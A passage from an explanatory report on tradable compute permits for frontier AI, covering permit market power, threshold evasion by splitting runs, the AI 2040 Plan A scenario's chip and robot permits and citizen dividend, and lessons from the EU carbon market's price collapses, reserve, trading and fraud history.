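For example, suppose a large developer and a group of small ones share 20 permits, and an extra permit is worth 20 minus the number that side already uses. The best division is 10 each, at a price of 10. If the large developer starts with 16, it should sell 6. But each extra sale lowers the price of all the permits it sells, so it makes the most money by selling 4 at a price of 12. If it starts with 4, it should buy 6, but it buys only 4 to hold the price down to 8. The distortion disappears only if it starts with exactly 10, the number it would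 use in a competitive market, but a regulator that already knew this number would have little need for a market.

Saving permits helps large sellers more than large buyers. Montero's *Market Power in Pollution Permit Markets* (2009), a survey, gives a numerical example in which permits are plentiful at first and scarce later. A large firm that holds the whole initial stock raises the opening price by 55% and total costs by 28%. A large firm that starts with none of the stock lowers the price by only about 4%, because sellers can wait, knowing it will have to buy more later. Giving most permits to the leading developer is therefore especially risky if permits can be saved.

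A large training run also needs many permits at once. If five developers hold 20 permits each and a frontier run needs 50, none of them can start one until others sell, and at most two can go ahead. A developer that has collected 40 permits needs only 10 more, but without them the first 40 are nearly useless, so the last seller can demand a very high price.

Waiting for a seller can be expensive too. In *Trading Frictions in Dynamic Cap-and-Trade Markets* (2026), firms get only occasional chances to trade, and those still short of allowances at the deadline pay a premium. The probability of getting no chance before the deadline is e^(−λτ), where λ is the average number of chances per year and τ is the time left in years. With an average of two chances a year and six months left, it is 37%. Firms that expect a high premium try harder to trade early, which keeps the premium down. A developer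 whose multiplier goes up after training may not have time to trade early.

### Why a rival may refuse to sell

Unlike most permit sellers, AI developers care what the buyer does with the permit, because the buyer may use it to train a competing model. Suppose again that a permit is worth 5 to Firm A and 2 to Firm B, so B would normally sell. If A's new model would cost B another 4 in lost sales, B won't accept less than 6. A won't pay more than 5, so they don't trade, and customers never get the better model. B might even buy permits it doesn't need to keep them away from A.

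Economists call this raising rivals' costs. Montero doubts that it changes permit trading as much as people assume. In his example, a large firm with power in both markets trades exactly as many permits as it would under perfect competition, because other effects cancel out its reluctance to sell. One of these effects is that the firm holds back output to keep product prices high, which leaves it with spare permits. This result depends on the example's numbers and on firms being able to adjust output smoothly, so it's less reassuring where one training run can decide who has the best model.

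Evidence from real permit markets is mixed. In the American sulphur market, four firms received 43% of the permits for 1995 to 1999, yet the two studies Montero reviews found no sign of market power. In California's market for nitrogen oxides, electricity generators appear to have used high permit prices to justify higher bids for their power. The closest match for AI may be the Fox River in Wisconsin, where a few paper mills and wastewater plants could trade pollution rights in the early 1980s. The gains from trade looked large, but only one trade is documented.

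Auctions can help, but in an ordinary auction large bidders can understate their demand to push the price down. Montero proposes giving each bidder a rebate, so that it pays only what its permits would have been worth to the other bidders. In the example with 20 permits, the large developer wins 10 at a price of 10 and would normally pay 100. The small developers would have valued those 10 permits at 50, so the large developer gets 50 back. It then has no reason to misstate its demand. In Montero's simulation of five polluters on a Chilean river, total compliance costs were $6.2 million a year under this auction, compared with $11.7 million under a uniform standard.

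Frontier AI has about as many developers as the five polluters considered here. But the rebate is designed for bidders who care only about their own permits. A developer that also wants to stop its rivals from training would still bid for more than it needs. A regulator would probably have to limit how many permits one company can hold, or cancel unused permits.

### Splitting runs to stay below the threshold

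Christoph recognises that developers may break up their workloads to avoid the rules. With a permit threshold of 10²⁶ operations, a developer planning a run of 3 × 10²⁶ could avoid needing a permit by training in four stages of 0.75 × 10²⁶, each starting from the model the last one produced, and calling them separate runs.

Regulators could remedy this by adding up the stages. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting all the compute a developer spends on a project, and suggests that regulators may want to target developers or model families instead of single models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes rules that apply once a company's total annual spending on AI research or compute passes a threshold. Splitting one run into four would not lower these totals. But a company-wide total includes harmless work, such as training a weather model. The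 rule would also have to combine the totals of subsidiaries and close partners, or companies would split themselves up instead.

### When each operation achieves more

The size of a training run is a rough guide to how dangerous the model is. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training compute a "very imperfect proxy" for risk and argues that compute thresholds shouldn't feed directly into high-stakes decisions. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, similarly want a threshold to be a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, partly because better algorithms could greatly reduce the compute an advanced model needs. Christoph relies on compute much more heavily, using it to determine how much training each developer may do. He agrees that "compute is not harm" and wants permits to work alongside evaluations, incident reporting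 and rules for particular uses.

Better algorithms weaken both the cap and the threshold. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every year, then after three years a fixed cap allows eight times as much effective training. If multipliers also fall from 1.5 to 0.8, it allows fifteen times as much. A model that once took 10²⁶ operations to train by then takes 1.25 × 10²⁵ and no longer needs a permit. *Certified Safe* (2024) describes this as the decay of compute thresholds. A regulator can lower the threshold each year, but it will then have to supervise more and more developers, including many that can't easily afford the paperwork.

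Christoph points out that carbon markets also took years to calibrate, and argues that imperfect pricing is better than none. But a tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same damage however advanced the factory that emits it, so a carbon regulator doesn't have to keep correcting for improvements in technology.

One way to make the correction is to measure capabilities directly. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recommends that the government track the abilities of frontier models with a combined index, ideally including some private tests that are harder to game. The government would use the results to adjust the minimums the paper proposes for how companies allocate compute. A permit regulator could similarly halve the compute each permit covers if the index showed that a unit of compute achieved twice as much as before. Developers would find it harder to plan a run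 a year ahead, but they would also have less reason to hoard permits, since a saved permit would cover less compute every year.

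## Auctioned permits to build computing capacity: AI 2040 Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, has permits for building chips and robots, whereas Christoph's permits would cover training runs. In the story, the US and China agree in 2029 to delay superintelligence (AI that is smarter than humans in every way) until 2040. Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and their four co-authors recommend the policies and intend the effects, such as the growth rates, as predictions.

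### National limits and special zones

The agreement slows AI research and makes all of it public. Automated industry could still grow extremely fast under those rules, so the countries also limit the number of machines. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, quotes a limit of fourfold annual growth in the production of robots and compute, and a 2032 US cap of 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents.

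Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, give a tighter limit of one doubling a year. Over three years, this allows growth to 8 times the starting amount, compared with 64 times under fourfold yearly growth. The two limits may refer to different years.

A fourfold limit is loose. If the world's stock of about 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026 kept growing at its recent rate of 2.6-fold a year, it would reach about 4.6 billion by January 2032, which is less than the cap for the US alone. The cap would bind only if automation had greatly sped up chip production. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates from data on US industry that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. Output of chips and robots could grow faster than that, because it starts as a small part of the economy, but probably not for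 long.

Each country, rather than a world regulator, enforces the caps on its own companies, and the other countries check compliance. Kokotajlo compares the process to the alliance between the US and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, with hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact.

The countries also confine AI-run industry to special economic zones, where inspectors monitor factories much as they monitor data centres. This makes machines easier to count, because large automated factories are banned everywhere else. The zones matter more for robots than for chips, because robots could be anywhere, while according to Rodriguez and Cox, about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that countries could declare.

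### What a permit is worth

Under Plan A, governments auction the permits and use the proceeds to pay every citizen, as the blog post *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* explains. In the plan, a permit for one robot costs around $200,000 in 2032.

Suppose a robot costs $30,000 to build, and the last company to get a permit expects the robot to earn $230,000 over its life. That company will pay up to $200,000 for the permit. Without a cap, companies would keep building until one more robot earned barely more than it cost, and a permit would be worth nothing. The LessWrong reviewer expects a price above $200,000, given the scenario's other assumptions.

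Because this is a cap-and-trade system, companies can resell permits. A company whose factory is behind schedule might sell 10,000 of them to one that is ready to build. Once a company has used a permit to build a robot, it can sell the robot but not the permit.

Companies would need a lot of credit, because they would pay for a robot's permit before the robot earns anything. Permits for a million robots would cost $200 billion, and banks could lend against unused permits.

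### Permits to build and permits to run

A construction permit limits the number of machines that exist, while an allowance for GPU-hours or operations limits how much computing companies do in a given period.

If a company uses one H100 for five years under a construction permit scheme, it surrenders one permit when the factory makes the chip, and the regulator has nothing more to count. With allowances for GPU-hours, someone has to record up to 43,800 hours of use, and the company has to surrender allowances at five annual deadlines. Construction permits are also easier to enforce, because only a few factories make advanced chips and the regulator can forbid them to deliver these chips without permits.

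But once the company has paid for the permit, it saves nothing on permits by leaving the chip idle. Over five years, the chip performs about 6.2 × 10²² operations at 40% of its peak speed and 9.4 × 10²² at 60%, and it needs only one permit in either case. So construction permits encourage companies to use each chip more heavily and keep it longer.

The permit doesn't restrict what the chip does, either. The company could use it to run a chatbot for two years and then switch to training without a new permit. About 32,500 H100s at 40% of peak can complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in three months. Plan A therefore needs separate monitoring inside data centres, and the same group's proposal for verified compute disclosures would require the kind of usage records that a construction permit doesn't require.

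A cap on yearly production limits the total stock only indirectly, because the stock also depends on how long chips stay in use. If factories may make 100 chips a year, the stock settles at 500 when companies keep each chip for five years and at 700 when they keep it for seven. Chip lifetime has little effect while production grows fourfold a year, because about three quarters of all chips are then less than a year old, but it becomes important when growth stops. Under a cap on the total stock, a company that scraps a chip could reuse its permit for a new one, which makes the permit a permanent right to own a chip.

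### Consumer chips

At first, the permits wouldn't cover consumer chips, such as gaming graphics cards, so someone could still start a secret AI project by buying enough of them. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* discusses the risk that one buyer could collect the equivalent of 5–10% of all 2026 consumer hardware without anyone noticing. If production grew tenfold, the same purchase would be only 0.5–1% of the total and much easier to hide.

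Under Plan A, if production of consumer chips looks likely to reach about twice its current level, governments might extend cap-and-trade to those chips, require a redesign that makes them useless for training AI, or do both. If they did both, ordinary consumer chips would need permits, but manufacturers could make as many redesigned chips as they liked. If a permit cost $50 and the redesign added $20 to the cost of a chip, a manufacturer would redesign most of its chips and buy permits only for customers who needed the ordinary kind.

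### Paying for the Citizen's Dividend

The scenario's Citizen's Dividend pays each American $45,000 in 2032. If the government sold permits for all 80 million robots at $200,000 each, it would raise $16 trillion, or about $46,000 for each of 350 million people, which is very close to that figure. But if 20 million robots already existed when the cap began, and their owners didn't have to buy permits, the government would sell only 60 million permits and raise $12 trillion, or about $34,000 per person. Revenue from chip permits would add to either total.

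More generally, if the government sells a permit once for each new machine, its yearly revenue is

revenue = p × N × (1 − 1/g)

where p is the permit price, N is the number of machines at the end of the year and g is the factor by which that number grew. With 80 million robots and a price of $200,000, revenue is $12 trillion if the number grew fourfold and $8 trillion if it doubled. If the number stays the same, the government sells permits only for replacements, or none at all if owners can reuse the old ones. People would still expect their dividend.

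The government could avoid this by renting permits out by the year. At an interest rate of 10%, five payments of about $48,000, one at the start of each year, are worth the same as $200,000 today. The government would then have an income even after the number of machines stopped growing, but inspectors would have to check every year that each machine still had a permit.

The dividend rises steeply after 2032, to about $1 million a year in 2035, according to ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, and $10 million by 2040, according to *Buying Into the Singularity*, a podcast with two of the scenario's writers. The increase from $45,000 in 2032 to $1 million in 2035 is 22-fold. An economy that doubles every year grows eightfold in that time, so the dividend's share of output would have to almost triple.

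The AI Futures Project expects the world economy to grow about 200-fold during the 2030s. US output per person was about $90,000 in 2025. If it also grew 200-fold, it would reach $18 million, and a dividend of $10 million per person would equal more than half of the country's output. Construction permits alone seem unlikely to raise that much. ITmedia describes the source of the money more broadly, as income from the use of AI and robots.

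### A capital tax and a basic income

An auctioned permit makes owning a machine more expensive, and the dividend shares the proceeds equally. Together they work much like a tax on capital that pays for a basic income. Growiec and colleagues conclude that policies which spread capital income widely are the most likely to reduce inequality permanently. People own capital very unequally. Growiec and colleagues cite Gini coefficients of 0.42 for US incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for publicly traded shares, on a scale where 0 means everyone has the same and 1 means one person has everything.

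Their model also covers countries where foreigners own many of the machines. If wages and AI services are left out, residents receive

(1 − τ)(1 − ζ)R + T

R is what the machines earn, ζ (zeta) is the share that foreigners own, τ (tau) is the tax rate and T is the money the government pays out. Suppose the machines earn 100 and foreigners own 40% of them. With no tax, residents get 60. If the government taxes the earnings at 30% and pays all the revenue to residents, they keep 42 as owners and receive 30 as a dividend, or 72 in total. A country that hosts foreign data centres could gain in the same way by auctioning permits, as long as the owners didn't build elsewhere.

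A tax applies to existing machines as well as new ones, but a permit requirement might not. If only new robots need permits, the cap makes the old ones more valuable, and their owners pay nothing for that gain. With 20 million old robots and a permit price of $200,000, those owners would gain up to $4 trillion.

### Giving the permits to citizens

In 2024 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested giving everyone a share of a future AI model's computing power to use, sell or donate. This idea is known as universal basic compute. Under Plan A's caps, a government could do something similar by giving the permits to citizens instead of auctioning them. Dividing five billion H100-equivalents among 350 million Americans would give each person about 14.

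Few people have use for a permit to install 14 chips, so most would sell. Brokers or banks would have to combine millions of small holdings into lots big enough for a data centre. If that market worked well, each person would end up with about as much money as an auction and a dividend would have given them, minus the fees. People would also have to decide when to sell, and some would sell too cheaply.

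The best argument for giving people the permits is political. Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* describes the worry that a basic income depends on the state continuing to support citizens whose labour is nearly worthless. Citizens would have more power to defend their income if they owned the capital, and perhaps could switch some of it off. But a permit would give them less power than owning a machine, because the state issues the permit and could stop recognising it.

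### Fixed ceilings without trade

In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation in California, published a draft international agreement that has no market. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires monitoring of runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Owners of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, must keep them in facilities that inspectors can monitor. At 40% of peak speed, 16 H100s would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

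Trade would defeat the purpose of these ceilings. If one developer could sell its right to a run of 10²⁴ operations to another, the buyer could do a run of 2 × 10²⁴. MIRI thinks nobody knows how to build superintelligence safely, so it doesn't want anyone to be able to buy the right to a larger run. Fixed ceilings also mean countries don't have to argue about how many permits each should get. But they raise no money and don't limit the number of smaller runs.

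*AI 2040 Plan A* calls a near-total halt "Plan S" and expresses some sympathy for it. According to passages quoted in *Executive summary*, a blog post about the scenario, Plan S is better if the agreement will last and more capable AI wouldn't help much with safety research. The scenario favors Plan A on the grounds that even a well-run halt could plausibly collapse within a decade or so and lead to another race.

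### Dividing the machines between countries

According to Semafor's *View*, the scenario reads a bit like a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed. Its authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening.

The LessWrong reviewer expects the robot cap to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. China has more robots than the US, so the US would object to caps based on existing numbers. Equal caps per person would reduce China's lead but still give it about four times as many robots, because it has about four times as many people. The US leads in compute, so it would benefit from compute caps based on existing numbers. The two countries could perhaps trade concessions on chips for concessions on robots, though they would first have to agree on what counts as a robot. Letting countries sell each other permits could make up for a bad division, but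 only if each trusted the other's count.

A critical essay, also called *AI 2040*, objects to how the scenario's countries decide which training methods to ban. They follow the majority of nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", which the essay sees as little more than a polite use of force. If they set caps the same way, a company that paid $200,000 for a permit would face the risk that next year's talks might double the supply. Governments could reduce that risk by fixing caps several years ahead, but they would then find it harder to respond to surprises.

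The reviewer worries that the caps could also divide Americans, with Democrats wanting strict caps to protect jobs and Republicans wanting high caps to create wealth. People who lived on the dividend would also have a reason to keep robots scarce if raising the cap reduced permit revenue. For example, if raising the cap from 80 million robots to 100 million lowered the permit price from $200,000 to $150,000, revenue from selling all the permits would fall from $16 trillion to $15 trillion.

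The reviewer also thinks 2032 is a bit late to start limiting robots, because a large shock to jobs could come around 2031 without regulation. One solution is to leave robots out of the main agreement and negotiate over them separately.

### More hardware if the deal fails

Tom Davidson objects that Plan A lets "dry tinder" pile up. Data centres keep growing while the agreement holds back research, so if the agreement collapsed, companies could race to superintelligence with far more hardware than they have now. Kokotajlo accepts the problem and says they might have ten or even a hundred times as much. A hundredfold increase would take just over three years if capacity grew fourfold a year, and more than six and a half if it doubled each year.

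AI 2040 Plan A proposes placing the new hardware where it won't outlast the deal. China would build its new data centres in Canada and the US would build its own in Mongolia, where the rival could quickly seize them. Each country would rather destroy its chips than let the other have them. Larsen concedes that building more data centres is wise only if secret AI projects are a serious threat and both the monitoring and the destruction are reliable.

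Companies would also pay less for a permit if they might lose the machine. If the robot that costs $30,000 earns its $230,000 evenly over five years, but there is a 10% chance each year that someone destroys it, it earns about $170,000 on average. The permit is then worth about $140,000 instead of $200,000.

The LessWrong reviewer isn't convinced that more hardware makes a collapse much more dangerous, because the risk may depend mostly on how much researchers know by then about making AI safe. Plan A could instead limit compute more strictly and rely less on controlling algorithms. That version would leave less spare hardware and might be easier to enforce, but the economy would probably grow more slowly.

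### If automation is slower than expected

Krier, quoted in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, argues that the plan gets a lot of economics wrong, partly because it assumes that AI will spread through the economy extremely fast. If Krier is right, companies might want only 30 million robots in 2032. The cap of 80 million would then have no effect, so permits would be worth nothing and the auctions would raise no money. The cap would do little harm to growth, but some people would still have lost their jobs to AI, and the government would have to pay their dividend from other taxes.

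## The EU carbon market: issuing, saving and trading allowances

The EU's carbon market, the Emissions Trading System (ETS), has twice had a cap that was too high. Companies had far more allowances than they needed, and the price collapsed. The ETS has run since 2005, so there is a long record of what goes wrong in an allowance market and how regulators try to fix it.

One allowance lets a company emit one tonne of carbon dioxide, or an amount of another greenhouse gas with the same warming effect. Power stations, factories, ships and flights within Europe all need allowances, and together they account for about 40% of EU emissions, according to the European Commission's *On the functioning of the European carbon market in 2024* (2025). Emissions from power and industry have halved since 2005. Not all of that fall is due to the market, because allowances were very cheap for much of that time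 and governments were also subsidising wind and solar power.

### From the fuel bill to the registry

Christoph writes that regulators can measure carbon at the smokestack, but most plants calculate their emissions from the fuel they burn:

emissions = fuel × energy content × emission factor

Suppose a power station burns 100,000 tonnes of coal. Each tonne contains 25 gigajoules of energy, and each gigajoule releases 0.0946 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The station has therefore emitted 236,500 tonnes of carbon dioxide and owes that many allowances. An inspector can check how much coal it burned against the supplier's invoices.

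Each plant follows a monitoring plan that a national regulator has approved. After the year ends, the company hires an independent verifier to check its emissions report, which is due by 31 March. Since companies pay their own verifiers, national accreditation bodies have to supervise the verifiers. The European Commission's *Technical information* (2025) counts 94 verifiers accredited for installations in 2024, when the market covered 8,704 installations.

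Regulators also check the reports, some much more thoroughly than others. Finland and Poland analysed every report in detail in 2024, while Belgium analysed 10% and Sweden 5%. Regulators across the system rejected only 37 reports, 30 of them in France. The low numbers elsewhere may mean that companies report honestly, or that some regulators didn't check carefully.

About 71% of these plants emit less than 50,000 tonnes a year, and only 567 emit more than 500,000. Countries can exempt the smallest plants if they limit their emissions in some other way. In 2024, fifteen countries exempted 621 plants, whose combined emissions were 0.3% of what the remaining plants emitted. An exemption threshold saves a lot of paperwork when a few large sources produce most of the pollution.

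Allowances exist only as entries in an electronic registry, which works much like online banking. By 30 September each year, a company has to surrender enough allowances to cover its emissions in the previous year. The penalty is €100 for each missing allowance, plus inflation since 2013, and the company still has to surrender the missing allowances later, so paying the fine never saves it money. Regulators fined 31 installations and 11 aircraft operators in 2024. From 2028, companies will also be able to surrender British allowances, according to the Centre for Aviation's *EU and UK finalise negotiations to link emissions trading systems* (2026).

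Companies can also, in effect, borrow allowances from themselves. They receive their free allowances for the current year by 30 June, three months before they have to cover last year's emissions, so a company that is short can use this year's allowances to make up the difference. It will then start the next year with fewer allowances.

### Auctions and free allocation

The cap falls by about 88 million allowances a year. EU law sets this reduction at 4.3% of a fixed baseline, so each cut is a larger share of the remaining cap. The cap for power, industry and shipping was 1,386 million in 2024 and 1,298 million in 2025. The annual reduction, a one-off cut of 27 million and some smaller adjustments brought it to 1,185 million in 2026. Under current law it would reach zero in 2039. In July 2026 the Commission proposed slower reductions after 2030 (Dwyer 2026, *Q&A*).

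Governments auction about 57% of allowances. The main auctions take place on Mondays, Tuesdays and Thursdays, while Germany holds separate ones on Fridays and Poland every other Wednesday, according to the European Commission's *Revised 2025 and 2026 EU ETS auction calendars published* (2025). Bidders submit sealed bids, and all winners pay the same price. Suppose an auction offers 100 allowances and receives bids for 60 at €76, 50 at €75 and 40 at €74. The first bidder gets 60, the second gets the remaining 40, and both pay €75.

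In 2025 governments held 213 auctions and sold 589 million allowances for €43.2 billion, according to *EU carbon markets 2026* (2026) by ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator. The average auction had only 24 bidders, and ten firms bought almost 90% of the year's total. Firms with no emissions to cover bought 77%, including 46% bought by banks and investment firms. Many of these firms buy on behalf of industrial companies, which often lack the expertise to bid or need allowances too rarely for bidding to be worthwhile.

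Companies got another 492 million allowances free in 2025. The EU had planned to phase out free allowances by 2034 and replace them with a charge on the carbon emitted in making imported goods. The Commission now wants to continue free allocation until 2038 for companies that plan to invest in cutting their emissions. In November 2026, governments and the European Parliament provisionally agreed to give energy-intensive industries about 121 million extra free allowances by 2030, according to The Brussels Times' *EU strikes carbon deal giving energy-intensive sectors millions in free allowances*.

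The conditions are also getting looser. A draft from late November would drop the duty to invest for companies that get fewer than 20,000 free allowances a year, about 30% of the total, according to mitk.am's *ԵՄ երկրները մինչև Սուրբ ծնունդ մոտենում են ածխածնային շուկայի վերափոխմանը* (2026). Free allowances are very hard to take away once companies depend on them, and AI companies would probably fight just as hard to keep theirs.

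### Two price collapses

The market's first phase ran from 2005 to 2007. Governments had no verified emissions data when they decided how many allowances to issue, so they relied heavily on companies' own estimates. The first verified figures, published in April 2006, showed that companies had emitted about 4% less in 2005 than their allowances permitted. The allowance price fell by more than half within weeks, from about €30.

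Companies couldn't carry first-phase allowances over into the second phase, which began in 2008. Just before the last deadline, an allowance was therefore worth a lot if the whole market was short and nothing if it wasn't. In a shortage, a company without an allowance would have had to pay a fine of €40 (the penalty was lower then) and also hand over a second-phase allowance, which cost about €20. If p is the probability of a shortage, then

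price ≈ p × (€40 + €20)

A 50% chance of a shortage gives a price of €30, and a 1% chance gives 60 cents. By the end of 2007, it was obvious there would be no shortage, and a first-phase allowance cost a few cents. Contracts for second-phase allowances were trading at more than €20 at the time, but nobody could convert one kind into the other.

The ban on carry-over at least kept the first surplus out of the second phase. The EU then allowed carry-over, and the next surplus lasted much longer. Factories produced less after the 2008 financial crisis, so they needed fewer allowances. By the end of 2012, companies had 1.75 billion left over, according to the European Commission's *Publication of the total number of allowances in circulation in 2025* (2026).

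Besides the recession, credits from outside the EU also added to the surplus. Companies could cover their emissions with credits from projects that cut emissions elsewhere, and they used about 1.1 billion of these in the second phase. If they had used allowances instead, the surplus would have been only about 650 million. A cap is much weaker when companies can use large numbers of credits from outside it.

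Carry-over kept the price above zero this time, but the surplus kept it low for years. The price was still well below €10 in 2015 (Budín, 2026, *EU ETS allowance surplus falls, but over 190 million to be withdrawn*).

### The Market Stability Reserve

The EU's remedy was the Market Stability Reserve, which started work in 2019. Each year the Commission counts the allowances in circulation, meaning those that companies and traders could still use. The result determines how many allowances it withholds from auctions, or adds to them, over twelve months:

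| Allowances in circulation | Change to auctions |
|---|---|
| More than 1,096 million | Withhold 24% of the number in circulation |
| 833 to 1,096 million | Withhold the excess over 833 million |
| 400 to 833 million | None |
| Less than 400 million | Add 100 million from the reserve |

The threshold between the top two rules is 1,096 million because both withhold about 263 million allowances at that point, so a tiny change in the count can't cause a sudden jump in supply.

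There were 1,148 million allowances in circulation at the end of 2024, so the Commission withheld 24% of that number, or about 276 million. A year later there were 1,023 million. That was 190 million above the lower threshold, so the Commission is withholding 190 million between September 2026 and August 2027.

Most allowances that enter the reserve never leave it. If the reserve holds more than 400 million allowances, the excess becomes permanently invalid. This rule had invalidated 3.2 billion allowances by the end of 2024, according to The Brussels Times' *EU carbon market reform seeks to end invalidation of surplus emissions permits*. That is about three years' worth of emissions from power stations and factories.

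The Commission proposed in April 2026 to stop destroying allowances. Governments and the Parliament provisionally agreed in October to keep destroying them but raise the limit from 400 million to 700 million (Kefeli, 2026, *EU agrees to raise ETS market stability reserve allowance threshold*). The Commission also wants to cut the rate of withdrawal from 24% to 12% starting in 2028. With 1,500 million allowances in circulation, that would reduce the amount withheld from 360 million to 180 million, so a surplus would last longer.

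The carbon price rose tenfold between 2017 and 2021, to more than €80. The reserve probably helped, but the EU also tightened the cap and gas prices rose sharply in 2021. Prices have moved around a lot since then:

| Period | Price per allowance |
|---|---|
| 2023, average | €83 |
| 2024, average | €65 |
| February 2025, peak | €81 |
| April 2025, low | below €60 |
| 2025, average | €74 |
| January 2026, peak | €90 |
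| March 2026, low | €64 |

The price recovered after March. The EU's charge on imports, which follows the average auction price, was €82.32 a tonne for the third quarter of 2026.

The reserve can't do much about swings like these because it responds slowly, and to the number of allowances rather than the price. The count for 31 December 2025 affects auctions until August 2027, twenty months later. *Mean-field model for pollution abatement via cap and trade mechanism* (Bonesini and Lanaro, 2026) models a regulator that adjusts the supply of permits continuously, balancing lower emissions against higher output. The model assumes that no company is big enough to affect the price, which is reasonable for carbon but would be a bad assumption for AI.

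### Why banks buy allowances

Suppose a power company has agreed to sell electricity next year at a fixed price, and generating it will emit a million tonnes of carbon dioxide. If the allowance price rises from €74 to €90 before the company buys, it loses €16 million. It could buy the allowances today, but that would tie up €74 million for a year. Instead it can sign a forward contract, which fixes the price now for delivery next year.

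A bank can offer this contract without betting on the carbon price. It borrows €74, buys an allowance, keeps it for a year and then delivers it. Storing an allowance costs practically nothing, so the bank's main cost is interest. The forward price should therefore be about

F = S × (1 + r)^T

where S is today's price (the spot price), r is the yearly interest rate and T is the number of years. At an interest rate of 3%, the one-year forward price is 74 × 1.03, or €76.22.

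If the forward price were €80, banks could borrow, buy allowances and sell them forward for a riskless profit of €3.78 per allowance. Competition between them would push the forward price down. If the forward price were €75, someone with spare allowances could sell them today, earn interest on the €74 and buy them back next year at the forward price, gaining €1.22 per allowance. This second trade works only if somebody has allowances they don't need yet, so in a market with no surplus the forward price can stay below the price the formula gives.

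In 2025 the spot price averaged €74 and the five-year forward price €88, a difference of about 3.5% a year. The European Central Bank was paying 2% on deposits by the middle of that year, but banks have to pay more than that to borrow for five years, and they also want a profit.

The positions reported by ESMA are consistent with this. On an average day in 2025, industrial companies and other non-financial firms had contracts to buy 368 million more allowances than they had contracted to sell. Banks and investment firms had contracts to sell 423 million more than they had contracted to buy. Investment funds accounted for most of the difference between the two figures.

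### Brokers, exchanges and clearing houses

Companies can also buy futures, which are standardised forward contracts that trade on an exchange. People who trade privately also use the exchange's prices as a reference. A company buying a very large number of allowances may not want to show its order to the whole market, because the price could rise before it finishes buying. A broker can arrange a private trade instead.

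About 90% of trading now takes place on exchanges. Private trades averaged about 4,000 tonnes in 2025, compared with 2,800 on exchanges.

The clearing house holds deposits from both sides of a futures trade and collects any losses every day. If a company bought futures on a million allowances at €90 in January 2026 and the futures price had fallen to €64 by March, it would have had to pay the clearing house €26 million in cash by then. The clearing house passes this money on to the sellers. If the company goes bankrupt, the clearing house has to cover only the losses since the last payment, and it can use the company's deposit for that.

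These payments can be a serious problem for a company that is only trying to fix its costs, because it has to find the cash now and will get the cheaper allowances only later. A private contract with a bank may not require daily payments, but the bank then bears the risk that the company defaults, and charges for it.

### Is there too much speculation?

Traders exchanged contracts and allowances covering 13.8 billion tonnes in 2025, worth €777 billion. That is about 13 times the number of new allowances that companies and bidders received that year. Banks and investment firms did 62% of the trading by value, and investment funds another 12%.

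The total in tonnes overstates how much money is at stake. Almost a quarter of it came from exchange-traded options, which give the holder the right to buy or sell at a set price. Options covering 3.3 billion tonnes cost only about €0.7 billion, or 22 cents a tonne.

Critics of speculation worry most about investment funds, which don't need allowances and trade mainly to profit from price changes. Funds' net position in allowance contracts rose from slightly below zero in 2024 to an average of 48 million allowances in 2025. They bought heavily late in the year as the price rose, then cut their positions sharply in early 2026 as it fell by 29%. ESMA describes funds as tending to follow the price, but they might also push it, and we can't tell which from the timing alone.

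The funds held only 9% of all positions, and their average net holding was less than 5% of the allowances in circulation. Higher energy prices and uncertainty about the EU's plans for the market were among the other reasons for the price to move. ESMA found no significant problems with the market's integrity or transparency.

### Tax fraud and stolen allowances

In the worst fraud in the market's history, criminals used allowances to steal value-added tax (VAT) in 2008 and 2009. Suppose a trader bought 10,000 allowances from another EU country at €15 each, paying €150,000 because cross-border purchases were free of VAT. The trader then sold them at home for €14.50 each plus 20% VAT, received €174,000, and disappeared without paying the €29,000 of tax. The trader made a profit of €24,000 despite selling the allowances at a loss.

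The buyer could claim the €29,000 back from the tax office, which had never received it. Someone could then sell the allowances abroad and start again. Criminals had done the same with mobile phones, but allowances were much more convenient because nobody had to ship them.

Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated in December 2009 that governments had lost about €5 billion to VAT fraud in the carbon market in eighteen months. In some countries, fraud may have accounted for up to 90% of trading. German courts later convicted bank employees who had taken part. France and Britain stopped charging VAT on these trades in 2009, and the EU changed its rules in 2010 to let countries make the buyer responsible for the tax, so that the seller never receives money it could keep.

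Thieves also stole the allowances themselves. In November 2010 they took 1.6 million from the Romanian account of Holcim, a cement company. In January 2011 they broke into accounts in several countries and took about 2 million more, worth nearly €30 million. One victim, a Czech trading company, lost 475,000 allowances around the time a bomb threat emptied the registry's offices.

The Commission stopped transfers across the EU on 19 January 2011, and some national registries stayed shut for months. Every country had its own registry, so thieves could break into the weakest one and quickly move the allowances elsewhere. Buyers also worried about having to return allowances that turned out to be stolen.

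The EU moved all accounts into a single registry in 2012. It tightened identity checks and log-in security, and delayed many transfers by 26 hours to give owners time to notice a theft. New rules also let people who had bought allowances in good faith keep them. Since 2018, EU law has treated allowances as financial instruments, which brings spot trading under the rules against market manipulation. ESMA now wants every trading account in the registry to have a standard company identifier, according to Cyprus Mail's *Financial firms drive majority of EU carbon market activity in 2025* (2026).

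Neither the tax fraud nor the thefts created any new allowances, so the cap still held. Taxpayers and the owners of the stolen allowances bore the losses.

### What would be different for compute

A compute regulator could copy the carbon market's registry rules almost unchanged. Compute allowances would be just as easy to steal or use for tax fraud as carbon allowances, so the regulator should delay transfers from the start rather than wait for a theft. The penalty rule would also work well, as long as the regulator could measure how much compute companies used.

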